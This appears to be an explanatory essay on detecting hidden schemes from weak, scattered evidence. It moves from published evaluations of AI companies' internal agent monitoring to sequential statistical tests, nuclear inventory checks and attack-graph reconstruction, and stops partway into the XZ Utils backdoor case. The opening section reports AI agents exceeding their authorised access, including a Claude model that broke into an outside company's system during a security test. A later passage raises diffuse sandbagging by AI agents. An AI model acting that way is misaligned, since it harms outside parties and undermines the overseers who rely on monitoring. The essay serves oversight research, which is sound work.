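*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how AI companies evaluate this kind of monitoring. It covers monitors that review the actions of a company's own agents after the agents have acted. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything on the subject. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned model might take.

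According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess either company's monitoring as a whole. Outsiders know something about the second row of the table above and very little about the rows below it.

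GovAI recommends that companies report four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks the system sends to human reviewers, the share of those the reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the pass rates mean little otherwise.

Anthropic has published the most on monitoring coverage. Its monitors read all outputs with extended reasoning from its most common agent tools, 25% of the exchanges in which those tools take significant actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If a monitor sampled 0.2% of exchanges at random, it would have a 1.6% chance of picking at least one of eight harmful exchanges. However, an exchange picked later may also include earlier parts of the session. At the end of August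 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Anthropic's April report includes one small result on how many attacks reach a person. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the later filters surfaced four. That is 80%, but with only five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic ran this test for only one of its two monitors and regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. It also had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour.

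Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains another appendix on internal monitoring and its evaluation. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report, so the reviewers could not check the monitoring figures against Anthropic's records. They expect future reviews to be done on different terms.

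Both companies have published delays for particular incidents. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. This suggests that a fast alert may still leave plenty of time for harm, though we can't tell from one incident what is typical.

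Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much longer delay. In January 2026 a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system during a security test. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed this one, and staff found it only after they came across more transcripts in August. They then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious. Finding an incident after seven months can still help a company fix its systems, but it cannot stop the intrusion.

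Anthropic nevertheless expects its monitoring to produce evidence of most kinds of serious misbehaviour by its agents, partly because a model that attacked once would probably attack again. It assumes that the model decides more or less independently at each opportunity. Anthropic argues that even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. This is correct, since with many opportunities the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%. But at that rate the chance of no attack is also about 37%, so if the model attacks at all, it attacks only once about 58% of the time. In those cases, reviewers would have no alert from a second attack to make them take the first one seriously.

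## Can one tell that something is wrong without knowing which steps are to blame?

The clerk's finance director detected the theft by looking at the total maintenance budget, without a single correct alert. Auditors can also be sure that accounts are wrong before they can say where. Totals help because innocent errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, while a thief's withdrawals all go in the same direction and add up.

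In the coffee warehouse example, all 100 crates are 2% short. An inspector who weighs 20 of them and judges each one separately has only about an 8% chance of noticing the shortfall. If the inspector instead compares the total weight of those 20 crates with the total on their labels, the chance rises to 44% at the same overall false-alarm rate. Comparing the totals for all 100 crates raises it to 98%, although no single crate looks suspicious.

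### Adding up weak evidence

The evidence can also arrive a little at a time. Suppose that each evening a shop manager compares the cash in the till with the day's recorded sales. If the cashier is honest, the shortage varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of £10. The manager wants to know whether the cashier is taking £10 a day.

For each evening the manager can work out a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evening's result is if the cashier is stealing than if the cashier is honest. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the natural logarithm of this ratio is

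score = (shortage / £10) − 0.5.

A shortage of £14 scores 0.9, so it is about 2.5 (e^0.9) times as probable under theft as under honesty. A shortage of £3 scores −0.2 and is weak evidence of honesty. If the evenings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the manager can add the scores.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, turned this into a test that can stop at any time. The manager first chooses acceptable rates of accusing an honest cashier (f) and of clearing a thief (m). These give an upper limit of about ln((1 − m)/f) and a lower limit of about ln(m/(1 − f)). With both rates at 1%, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. Each evening the manager adds the new score to the running total. If the total passes the upper limit, the manager concludes that the cashier is stealing, and if it passes the lower one, the manager clears the cashier. Otherwise the manager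 waits for another evening.

| Evening | Shortage | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £14 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | £3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | £19 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | £8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | £16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | −£2 | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 | £17 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | £12 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

The largest shortage, £19, would occur by chance on about one evening in 35 if the cashier were honest, so no sensible manager would investigate on that basis alone. But on the eighth evening the total passes 4.6, and the eight results together are about 110 times as probable if the cashier is stealing as if the cashier is honest. The manager still can't say on which evenings money went missing. Even on the sixth, when the till held £2 too much, the cashier may well have stolen.

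With these limits, the test reaches a decision in about ten evenings on average. A test with a fixed number of evenings would need 22 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no equally reliable test between two precisely stated possibilities needs fewer observations on average.

The base rate still matters. If one cashier in 1,000 steals, a likelihood ratio of 110 raises the probability that this cashier is stealing to only about 10%. That justifies looking more closely at the cashier, but not firing them.

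According to an encyclopedia article, *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that this kind of test could have helped to identify Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many patients, well before he was caught. An excess of deaths among a doctor's elderly patients can be suspicious even though a single death rarely is. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, though, and a health service that tested every doctor this way would also have to investigate some innocent ones with unusually frail patients.

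### When nobody knows when the scheme began

Wald's test assumes that the cashier is either stealing throughout or honest throughout. Suppose instead that six honest evenings, with shortages of −£6, £4, −£11, £9, −£3 and £1, came before the eight in the table. Those six evenings bring the total down to −3.6, and the eight evenings of theft then raise it only to 1.1. With a few more honest evenings at the start, the manager might have cleared the cashier and stopped counting before the theft began.

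The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, which never lets the total fall below zero. If x is the latest shortage in standard deviations, the new total is

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k),

and the manager investigates when S exceeds a limit h. The constant k is usually half the shift that one hopes to find, here 0.5. During the six honest evenings the total rises once, to 0.4, and is back at zero when the theft starts. It then follows the last column of the table. With h set at 4, the manager investigates on the eighth evening of the theft.

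A test that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians describe it by how long it runs on average before an alarm. With these settings, the cumulative-sum test raises a false alarm about once every 336 evenings if nobody is stealing, and it catches a theft of £10 a day after about eight. If the manager instead judged each evening separately, a shortage limit of £27.50 would produce false alarms equally often, but catching the same theft would take 25 evenings on average. The cumulative-sum test needs about 27 evenings to catch a theft of £5 a day, by which time the cashier has taken more than £130, compared with about £80 at £10 a day.

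Bourazas explains in course slides on quality control that judging only the latest observation works well for large, abrupt shifts but wastes the information in other recent observations. For large shifts, it can even work better than a cumulative sum. If the cashier takes £40 on a single evening, the £27.50 limit catches it that evening 89% of the time, while a cumulative sum that starts from zero catches it only 31% of the time.

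Resetting the total discards old evidence that might later have proved useful. But keeping all the evidence can hide a late theft that follows a long honest period. Avenhaus (1982) reports in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* that Pike, Woods and Rose found this weakness in several tests for missing nuclear material.

### One yearly balance or twelve monthly ones

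Avenhaus asked how nuclear inspectors should use repeated inventories. At the end of each period, an inspector takes the opening stock, adds the material that came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock actually present. Unlike the IAEA's item sampling, this balance can show that material is missing without identifying any defective item.

Avenhaus analyses this as a game. A plant operator who wants to divert a fixed total amount, M, decides how to divide it among the periods of a year. The operator can take it all in one period (an abrupt loss) or spread it over the year (a protracted loss). The inspector doesn't know the division and must choose a test with a fixed false-alarm rate.

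For protracted losses, the test with the best guarantee ignores every inventory between the first and the last. It uses only the balance for the whole year, and its detection probability is

Φ(M/σ − z),

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly balance, z is the number of standard deviations at which the inspector raises an alarm, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

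The proof compares the inspector's best test with the operator's best way of dividing the loss among periods. An inspector who knew the division would weight each period's balance to match it. Avenhaus shows that these weights are all equal for the division that is hardest to detect, so the best test against it adds up the balances. The sum depends only on the total loss, so the operator can't lower this test's detection probability by choosing another division. No other test can guarantee a higher detection probability, since none does better against the hardest division.

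Adding the balances also cancels the errors in every stocktake except the first and last. If an inspector overestimates the stock at the end of June, June's loss looks too small and July's looks too large by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the yearly total.

Suppose the coffee warehouse takes stock at the start of the year and at the end of every month. Each stocktake has a standard error of 1 tonne, and the records of deliveries are exact. A monthly balance compares two stocktakes, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4 tonnes. So is that of the yearly balance, for the same reason. A thief takes 4.8 tonnes over the year, and the owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. The detection probabilities are roughly as follows:

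| How the thief takes 4.8 tonnes | One yearly balance | Twelve monthly balances, judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tonnes every month | 96% | 11% |
| All in one month | 96% | 79% |

The owner could detect the steady thief even more reliably by looking for a downward trend across all thirteen stocktakes. A test designed for equal monthly losses would detect that thief more than 99.9% of the time, but it would succeed only 69% of the time if the thief took everything in January. The yearly balance is safer for an owner who can't predict what the thief will do.

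Avenhaus could not derive the best possible test for abrupt losses, even with only two periods. But among tests that use a weighted sum of the balances, the plain sum again gives the best guarantee.

The yearly balance is the surest way to detect a loss, but it does not show when the loss occurred, so one test cannot serve every purpose. According to Avenhaus, the only reasons to use the intermediate inventories are to find out when a loss happened or to notice it sooner.

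### Certainty and speed

If the thief takes all 4.8 tonnes in January, the monthly test has a 78% chance of revealing the loss at the end of January. The yearly test has a 96% chance, but the owner must wait another eleven months for the result. Nuclear safeguards are supposed to detect losses both reliably and quickly, and Avenhaus found that these aims conflict. In the numerical examples, more frequent inventories lowered the overall chance of detection and did not always shorten the expected time to detection.

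Choosing between the two aims requires an estimate of how much worse late detection is than early detection. Avenhaus's game-theoretic model of quick detection includes such values but can't be used to determine them, and the paper ends with a request that politicians, inspectors and plant operators say what they want. Tests like Wald's and Page's also have no fixed date for a final verdict, which is a problem because states without nuclear weapons wanted the inspectors to confirm at regular intervals that nothing was missing.

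One might run several tests at once, each designed for a different pattern of loss. Avenhaus reports that experts rejected this as impractical because they could not control the combined false-alarm rate. But dividing the permitted rate among the tests is a crude way to control it. The warehouse owner could allow 4% for the yearly balance and 1% for all the monthly ones together. The yearly balance would still detect the theft 95% of the time, and the monthly balances would have a 60% chance of revealing the January theft within the month. In this example, adding a good chance of early detection lowers the yearly balance's chance of detecting the theft by only about one percentage point. This fits Avenhaus's observation that second-best procedures are often not far behind the best.

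### Forty guilty records among ten thousand

In the examples so far, the theft has affected either most of the observations or one of them heavily. A plain total is much less useful when a scheme instead consists of a few slightly odd records among thousands of innocent ones. Statisticians study this problem with the rare-and-weak model, which owes much to the mathematician Yuri Ingster and to Donoho and Jin's *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004).

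In this model, a monitor gives each of n records a suspicion score. Innocent records' scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fraction n^(−β) of the records are guilty, and their scores average √(2r ln n) higher. A larger β means fewer guilty records, and a larger r means each one stands out more. The highest score among n innocent records is typically around √(2 ln n), so when r is below 1, the average guilty record scores lower than the most suspicious innocent one.

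With n = 10,000 and β = 0.6, about 40 records are guilty. How far their scores must shift depends on what the defender wants to do. The formulas below are those given by Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, and the last column applies them to the example:

| What the defender wants | r must exceed | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| To tell that some records are guilty | β − 1/2 if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4; (1 − √(1 − β))² if 3/4 < β < 1 | 1.4 |
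| To identify most of the guilty records | β | 3.3 |
| To identify all of them without error | (1 + √(1 − β))² | 7.0 |

At shifts between 1.4 and 3.3 standard deviations, the defender may be able to tell that guilty records exist but can't pick them out. At a shift of 1.4, only about four of the 40 most suspicious records would be guilty. At 3.3, a defender who flagged every score above 3.3 would catch about 20 guilty records and four or five innocent ones.

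These boundaries are large-sample results. As n grows, the sum of the best test's false-alarm and miss rates approaches 0 above the detection boundary and 1 below it, which is no better than guessing. With only 10,000 records, the change is gradual. At a shift of 1.4, a standard bound shows that the two error rates of any test add up to at least 36%, so a "detectable" shift can still be hard to detect.

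Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their examples, with β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, detection should in theory succeed eventually as the number of records grows. Yet with ten billion records, the expected signal at the most informative point is still only 2.3 standard deviations, below their approximate alarm limit of 2.5.

Collecting more records helps much more with detection than with identification. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, give the boundary for identification as √(−2 ln ε), where ε is the guilty fraction, so the boundary does not depend on the number of records. If the firm examined 100,000 records with the same guilty fraction, 0.4%, it would still need a shift of 3.3 to identify most of the guilty ones. But β would fall to 0.48, and defenders can detect much smaller shifts when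 β is below 0.5. To identify the guilty records, the firm would have to learn more about each one, for example by finding out who owns each supplier.

### Higher criticism

A defender can tell that some records belong to an attack, without knowing which ones, by counting how many score above a certain level. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) simulates a million records, including about 1,000 that stand for the attack and have scores averaging two standard deviations higher than the rest. About 233 harmless records should score above 3.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15. The attack records add about 67, which is more than four times that standard deviation, so something is almost certainly wrong. But more than three-quarters of the 300 records above 3.5 are harmless.

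The defender doesn't know in advance which level will be most revealing, so the higher criticism statistic checks many. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested measuring the excess over the expected number in standard deviations, which here gives −0.43, and treating a value of 2 or more as a sign of real effects somewhere among the tests.

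Donoho and Jin extended this from one significance level to a whole range. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each record, find its p-value, the probability that an innocent record would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ to pₙ.
3. For each i up to n/2, calculate √n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), and take the largest result.

The third step compares i/n, the share of records with p-values up to pᵢ, with pᵢ, the share one would expect if all the records were innocent. Since the largest of many results is often high by chance, Tukey's limit of 2 is too low. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, a limit of about 3.3 gives a 5% false-alarm rate for a version of the statistic that leaves out p-values below 1/n because they make it erratic.

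Donoho and Jin proved that, in large samples, higher criticism works everywhere above the detection boundary, and that using it doesn't require knowing how many records are guilty or how large the shift is. The highest single score works equally well only when guilty records are very rare, with β at least 3/4. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails in this model when β is above 1/2, because random variation among the innocent records is much larger than the signal. A plain sum of the scores has the same problem. With 40 guilty records in 10,000 and a shift of 1.4, the guilty records add 56 to the total, but chance moves it by about 100 in either direction.

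The basic theory assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the scores of all attack records are shifted by the same amount on average. Statisticians have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) shows that higher criticism remains optimal for a much wider class of distributions. Jin and Ke find that some kinds of correlation between records leave the detection boundary unchanged, although the defender must know the correlations and use a modified statistic.

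It is harder to tell that something is wrong without a reliable picture of innocent records. Donoho and Jin compared the activity of 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia and obtained a higher criticism score of 6.1. If the scores for unaffected genes were independent and exactly normal, a result that high would occur by chance about once in 20,000 times. When they shuffled the real data to remove any true differences, the probability was about one in 100. The result is still significant, but the evidence is far weaker than the first calculation suggests. Overseers of AI agents may face a worse version of this problem with diffuse sandbagging. They need to know how well an honest agent would have done to recognise many slightly poor pieces of work as a pattern, and they may have no honest agent to use for comparison.

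### What no test can find

All these methods depend on the monitor's data being different in some way when a scheme is under way. The total variation distance measures this difference as the largest change in the probability of any event between the two cases. No test's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. If the data have the same distribution in both cases, the distance is zero. Every likelihood ratio is then 1 and every score in Wald's test is 0, so the total never changes, however long the defender waits.

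Even so, a different view of the same events may make the scheme obvious. Suppose a clerk works in Leeds on half of all days and in York on the other half, and signs for payments in both places. Two records show the clerk signing at 10:42 on the same day, one in Leeds and the other in York. Each record is normal alone, but the clerk can't have been in both cities at once, so at least one record must be false. A monitor that compares records can detect this from the pair alone. If the false records have the same mix of places, times and amounts as the genuine ones, a monitor that reads one record at a time can do no better than an AUROC of 0.5, however many records it reads.

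A company can also lose such evidence after collecting it. If it keeps only a suspicion score for each record, both signatures will have ordinary scores, and no later analysis of the scores can reveal the contradiction. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) makes a related point that if a statistician reduces several measurements per observation to one number, the detection boundary for those numbers may not be the true boundary for the original data. The original records may therefore contain strong evidence of a scheme even when higher criticism finds nothing in the scores.

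Looking at more records together can also make an attack harder to detect, because most of the added records are usually harmless. If the 40 attack records were among a million instead of 10,000, the shift needed for detection would rise from 1.4 to 2.5 standard deviations, and the shift needed to identify most of them from 3.3 to 4.5. In 2026, researchers found that AI monitors that pool weak evidence across many user accounts outperform monitors that read one session at a time, but that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

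## How do investigators rebuild a scheme from its traces?

Once the clerk's firm knows that money is missing, an investigator still has to find the eight records that belong to the scheme among the week's 10,000. Investigators usually start from one suspicious record and follow its connections to others. In the week of twelve alerts, the investigator has two good starting points, the second invoice and the third payment, which the monitor correctly flagged.

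### Joining alerts by cause and effect

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Peng Ning and colleagues joined two alerts when the result of one action was what the other action needed. Burkow and colleagues count this among the classical methods of alert correlation, the task of working out which alerts belong together. To use it, the clerk's firm would first write down what each kind of action needs and what it makes possible:

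| Action | What it needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Register a supplier | Nothing | Invoices from that supplier |
| Enter an invoice | A registered supplier | Payment of that invoice |
| Release a payment | An unpaid invoice | A ledger entry for the cost |
| Make a ledger entry | A payment | Nothing further |

The two correct alerts don't connect directly, because the third payment settled the third invoice, not the second. A payment needs an invoice, so the monitor must have missed the third invoice. Both invoices need a registered supplier, so it must have missed a registration too. The investigator looks up these records and finds that both alerts lead back to the same registration. Ning and colleagues later used gaps between alerts in this way to guess which steps a detector had missed.

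However, the two alerts don't imply a first invoice or a first payment. To find those, the investigator has to work forwards from the registration and list everything anyone did with that supplier. This adds the first invoice, the first two payments and the ledger entry, which completes the eight.

Every honest payment also has an invoice and a registration behind it, so a complete chain is not evidence of theft. Correlation groups related records, but the investigator must still find out who owns the supplier. False alerts can also be linked by chance, and Burkow and colleagues warn that they may produce attack paths that never existed.

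### Tracing backwards and forwards

On a computer, the equivalent of the firm's paperwork is a provenance graph, a map of what each program interacted with. In *NODLINK* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the graph's nodes are running programs (called processes), files and network addresses. An arrow joins two nodes when data or control passes from one to the other, for example when a process writes to a file or starts another process.

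*SherAgent* describes BackTracker, a system in which King and colleagues used such records to follow the chain of events backwards from an alert. According to *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020), an analyst usually traces backwards from a symptom to find the root cause, then forwards from the cause to find what else it affected.

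In the invented log below, an alert goes off at 9:10, when an unfamiliar program contacts an outside address. The backward trace starts from that alert and collects every earlier event that could have influenced it, leading back to an email attachment. The forward trace starts from the attachment and collects every later event it could have influenced.

| Time | Event | Backward trace | Forward trace |
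|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The email program saves an attachment | Yes | Yes |
| 9:02 | The spreadsheet program reads the staff rota | Yes | No |
| 9:05 | The spreadsheet program reads the attachment | Yes | Yes |
| 9:06 | The spreadsheet program starts an unfamiliar program | Yes | Yes |
| 9:07 | The unfamiliar program reads the customer list | Yes | No |
| 9:08 | The unfamiliar program changes a settings file | No | Yes |
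| 9:10 | The unfamiliar program contacts an outside address | Yes | Yes |
| 9:20 | The spreadsheet program saves the budget | No | Yes |

Four events appear in both traces, and they form the path from the attachment to the alert. On a real computer, this intersection can be far smaller than either trace. Keeping only the intersection removes the rota and the budget, which have nothing to do with the attack. But it also removes two events that were part of the attack, the reading of the customer list and the change to the settings file. An analyst would then know how the intruder got in, but not what the intruder took or what else needs repair.

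The budget is in the forward trace only because the spreadsheet program was still open at 9:20. The log records that the program read the attachment and later saved the budget, but not whether anything from the attachment went into the budget. Investigators therefore have to assume that it might have.

Programs that run for days or weeks make this problem much worse. Suppose a program reads 200 files and writes a new file after each one. The first new file can depend on only one input file, but the last can depend on all 200. That gives 20,100 possible dependencies, of which perhaps 200 are real. Researchers call this dependency explosion. One remedy is execution partitioning, which splits the program's activity into separate jobs, such as one for each document, so that investigators can trace a single job.

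The clerk's login has the same effect as a long-running program. Tracing through the login returns all 100 of the clerk's actions that week, while tracing through the fake supplier returns only the eight that were part of the scheme.

Real graphs can be too large for anyone to read. Hassan and colleagues studied an exercise in which staff at the security company Symantec imitated a known espionage group for several days. The attack alone produced a graph with 1,541 nodes and 2,342 arrows, only 26 of which had raised alerts. Li, Dong and colleagues give an example with more than 20,000 events, about 200 of them relevant. They report that one earlier detector could return a graph of more than 100,000 nodes for an attack that involved fewer than 100.

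### Keeping the graph small

RapSheet, a system by Hassan and colleagues, keeps the alerts and drops most of what lies between them. It looks for an alert that no earlier alert led to, traces forwards from there, keeps only the branches that contain further alerts, and arranges the alerts in order of time. The result, which they call a tactical provenance graph, was about a hundredth of the size of the full graph for the Symantec exercise.

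RapSheet then scores each group of alerts by how closely its order matches that of a typical attack. It first gives every alert between 3 and 15 points:

points = (2 × severity) + likelihood,

where severity and likelihood each run from 1 to 5. It then finds the longest series of alerts that follows the expected order, skipping any that don't fit, and multiplies their points together.

Suppose a group contains five alerts, which occurred in this order:

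1. Someone ran a suspicious program (8 points).
2. The program explored the network (6 points).
3. It arranged to restart with the computer (9 points).
4. It moved to another computer (10 points).
5. It sent data out (12 points).

The expected order puts the third of these before the second, so the longest matching series has four alerts and includes only one of that pair. RapSheet picks the series with the higher product, 8 × 9 × 10 × 12, or 8,640. That is 160 times the score the same five alerts would get in reverse order, when the longest matching series would contain only two of them and the product would be 9 × 6, or 54. But the product also grows with the number of alerts, so a busy, uncompromised computer could score highly if enough of its false alerts happened to occur in the right order.

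An earlier approach scored each unbroken path through the graph separately. Hassan and colleagues found that this missed some context, because one malicious program can start several others, each with its own path. RapSheet's graph keeps those branches together.

NodLink, a system built by Li, Dong and colleagues, first marks the suspicious nodes and then looks for the smallest part of the graph that joins them all. This is called a Steiner tree problem, and it resembles linking several towns with as little road as possible. Finding the exact answer is impractical in a large graph, so the standard shortcut takes the suspicious nodes one at a time and joins each to the others by the shortest available path. NodLink uses a faster version with a proven limit on how far the result can exceed the ideal size. It repeats the search every ten seconds and keeps the most suspicious older events in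 memory so that it doesn't lose track of a slow attack. In a two-day trial at hospitals, universities and factories, it detected seven real attacks.

The smallest connection may leave out much of the scheme. If the clerk's eight steps form a graph in which each step is joined to the steps that directly depend on it, two equally short paths connect the second invoice to the third payment. One goes through the supplier's registration and the third invoice, and the other goes through the second payment and the ledger entry. Each path contains four of the eight steps, and an investigator who found only the path through the ledger entry would miss the crucial registration.

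Tracing an attack also requires old records. Hassan and colleagues found that commercial monitoring tools typically keep only a few days of detailed logs. Symantec's tool allowed one gigabyte per computer by default, enough for a couple of days or perhaps a week, while intrusions can last for months. RapSheet therefore saves a "skeleton" of the graph, with just enough events to link existing alerts to each other and to future ones. This cut storage by up to 87%. But the discarded events cannot be recovered, which could hamper an investigator who later starts from a tip instead of an alert.

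Even one missing type of record can split the graph into disconnected pieces. Hassan and colleagues found that this happened with many attacks unless they also logged a kind of message that Windows programs send one another. They point out that several earlier systems had not collected those messages.

### What newer systems do differently

Unlike RapSheet and NodLink, Burkow and colleagues' DeepChronos uses an attack's history to classify single events. It assigns a network connection to a phase of an attack only if the earlier phases are already in its history for the addresses involved, the connection fits what is known about that phase (its protocol and direction, for example), and a neural network flags the traffic as suspicious. It may therefore classify the same connection as a break-in if a scan came before it and as harmless if nothing did.

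A strict rule of this kind can turn one missed step into several. To test this, Burkow and colleagues erased the history for 30% of the connections in the second phase of an attack. The original system then missed 514 second-phase connections, apparently almost all of those with erased histories. When they changed the rule so that the system could recognise the second phase without having seen the first, it missed only 13, but it became less accurate on the fourth phase.

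Apart from that deliberate erasure, Burkow and colleagues gave DeepChronos the correct history of each attack. In real use it would have to rely on its own earlier judgements, and one mistake could distort later judgements. The tests also assumed a single known order of phases. The results show that a correct history helps, but they don't measure how well DeepChronos would build one itself.

Other recent systems give the investigation to language models. *SherAgent* (2026) notes that tracing through a graph stalls when an entity or connection is missing from the records. Its system has a language model repeatedly query the logs and filter the results as it works backwards. *Minos* (2026) divides the work among four AI agents, one of which plans the search by forming hypotheses about what the intruder did. The four agents did better than a single agent.

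A language model can also invent connections. According to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), the first system to write readable attack reports with a language model needed several stages of checking and a filter for invented details, partly because its graphs were full of irrelevant events. The paper's system, ANCHOR, gives the model information about what is normal at the site and carries confirmed findings from one period of logs to the next. With the same language model, ANCHOR produced better investigations.

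More context does not always help an analyst or a program. Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, found that rebuilding the events around an alert made it much easier to tell real attacks from false alarms, but adding predictions of what would happen next had mixed effects. On one computer, predictions 40 minutes ahead raised the average position of real attacks in the queue from 22nd to between 8th and 9th, but the benefit varied with how far ahead the system looked. Early alerts were the hardest to judge from past events alone, because few events that looked like an attack had happened yet.

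Investigators can also be unsure of the order of events because computers' clocks can be wrong. If two clocks could each be off by up to ten seconds, timestamps 15 seconds apart don't prove which event came first. *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. RapSheet partly avoids this problem by using messages between computers, since anything that happened before one computer sent a message must have happened before the other received it.

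Heinzl and Nissl also examined 38 papers on detectors that use provenance records. In 28, the researchers either trusted the records or said tampering was out of scope. None of the 38 says which conclusions would still hold if some records were deleted, delayed or forged.

### Where chains break

Finding out why reconstruction fails requires attacks whose every step is already known. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) ran seven software supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the victim then installs or uses. They ran them in a test network alongside ordinary activity such as web browsing and software updates. Four used malicious packages of the kind found in public collections of Python and JavaScript code. The other three involved a tampered installer, leaked credentials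 for a company's automated build system, and a machine-learning model with a hidden backdoor.

Tan and colleagues collected about 590,000 records and marked 2,919 of them by hand as traces of the attacks. A program then looked for the main steps of each attack, such as the installation, the download of further code, the outbound connection and the theft of data. It graded each link between neighbouring steps that it found:

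| Grade | What the records had to show | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | A path of at most eight hops from one step to the next | 0 |
| Weakly connected | No path, but the later step came within an hour | 4 |
| Gap | Neither | 4 |

The program could not trace any link from one step to the next. The four weak links spanned 2 to 40 minutes, and the gaps spanned 1.8 to 144.8 hours. A weak link is poor evidence because it requires only the right order and timing, which an unrelated event on a busy network could easily have.

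The gaps in the chains usually came after the intruder got in. The program found the installation or login in every scenario where Tan and colleagues expected one, but it missed 14 later steps: five downloads, four outbound connections and five thefts of data.

Most of these failures occurred because the program did not correctly interpret records that the defenders already had. Tan and colleagues checked all 14 by hand and found at least some evidence in the logs for every one. In ten cases, the program's rules, which were deliberately cautious and the same for every scenario, did not recognise the evidence. The other four were data thefts in which the logs showed network traffic but did not make clear whether it carried anything stolen.

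In one scenario, the program recognised only the installation. All 73 Python processes in the attack had the same working folder, and Tan and colleagues note that an analyst could use this detail alone to attribute the whole chain. The rules didn't check for it, and a link like this folder, or the fake supplier in the clerk's case, helps only if somebody thinks to use it.

Some finer details were missing from the logs. Tan and colleagues also divided the attacks into 47 smaller steps, of which 37 left at least one marked record. Of the other ten, nine took place entirely in the computer's memory and one was hidden by encryption. All ten came after the break-in, when the intruder was exploring the system, gathering data or looking for passwords. An investigator relying on these logs might prove that an intrusion happened but not be able to tell what the intruder looked at.

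Additional logs helped only if they covered a missing step or shared an identifier, such as a process number or network address, with the existing logs. The best single type of log revealed less than 40% of the expected steps, and a well-chosen pair revealed about 1.6 times as many. Requiring signs of later steps also reduced false alarms. Tan and colleagues flagged 74 harmless periods of activity when they searched only for the first step of an attack, but only 21 when they also required signs of later steps. They still caught all seven attacks.

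The study covers only seven attacks, and its program is simpler than the newest systems. The cut-offs of eight hops and one hour are somewhat arbitrary. Still, its main finding plausibly applies to other kinds of investigation, because proving that two things happened is often much easier than proving that one led to the other.

### Two cases that began with one anomaly

In real investigations, a single oddity sometimes leads to the whole scheme. We hear about these cases because someone solved them. If 99 similar oddities led nowhere for each one that exposed a plot, the published stories would look much the same. Two recent cases can therefore show how investigators reconstruct a scheme, but not how often they succeed.

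The first case concerns XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. On 29 March 2024, the database developer Andres Freund announced that someone had put a backdoor in it. His announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), lists the first signs. Remote logins were using too much processor time, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of the normal 0.3, and a tool that checks programs for memory errors had reported problems.

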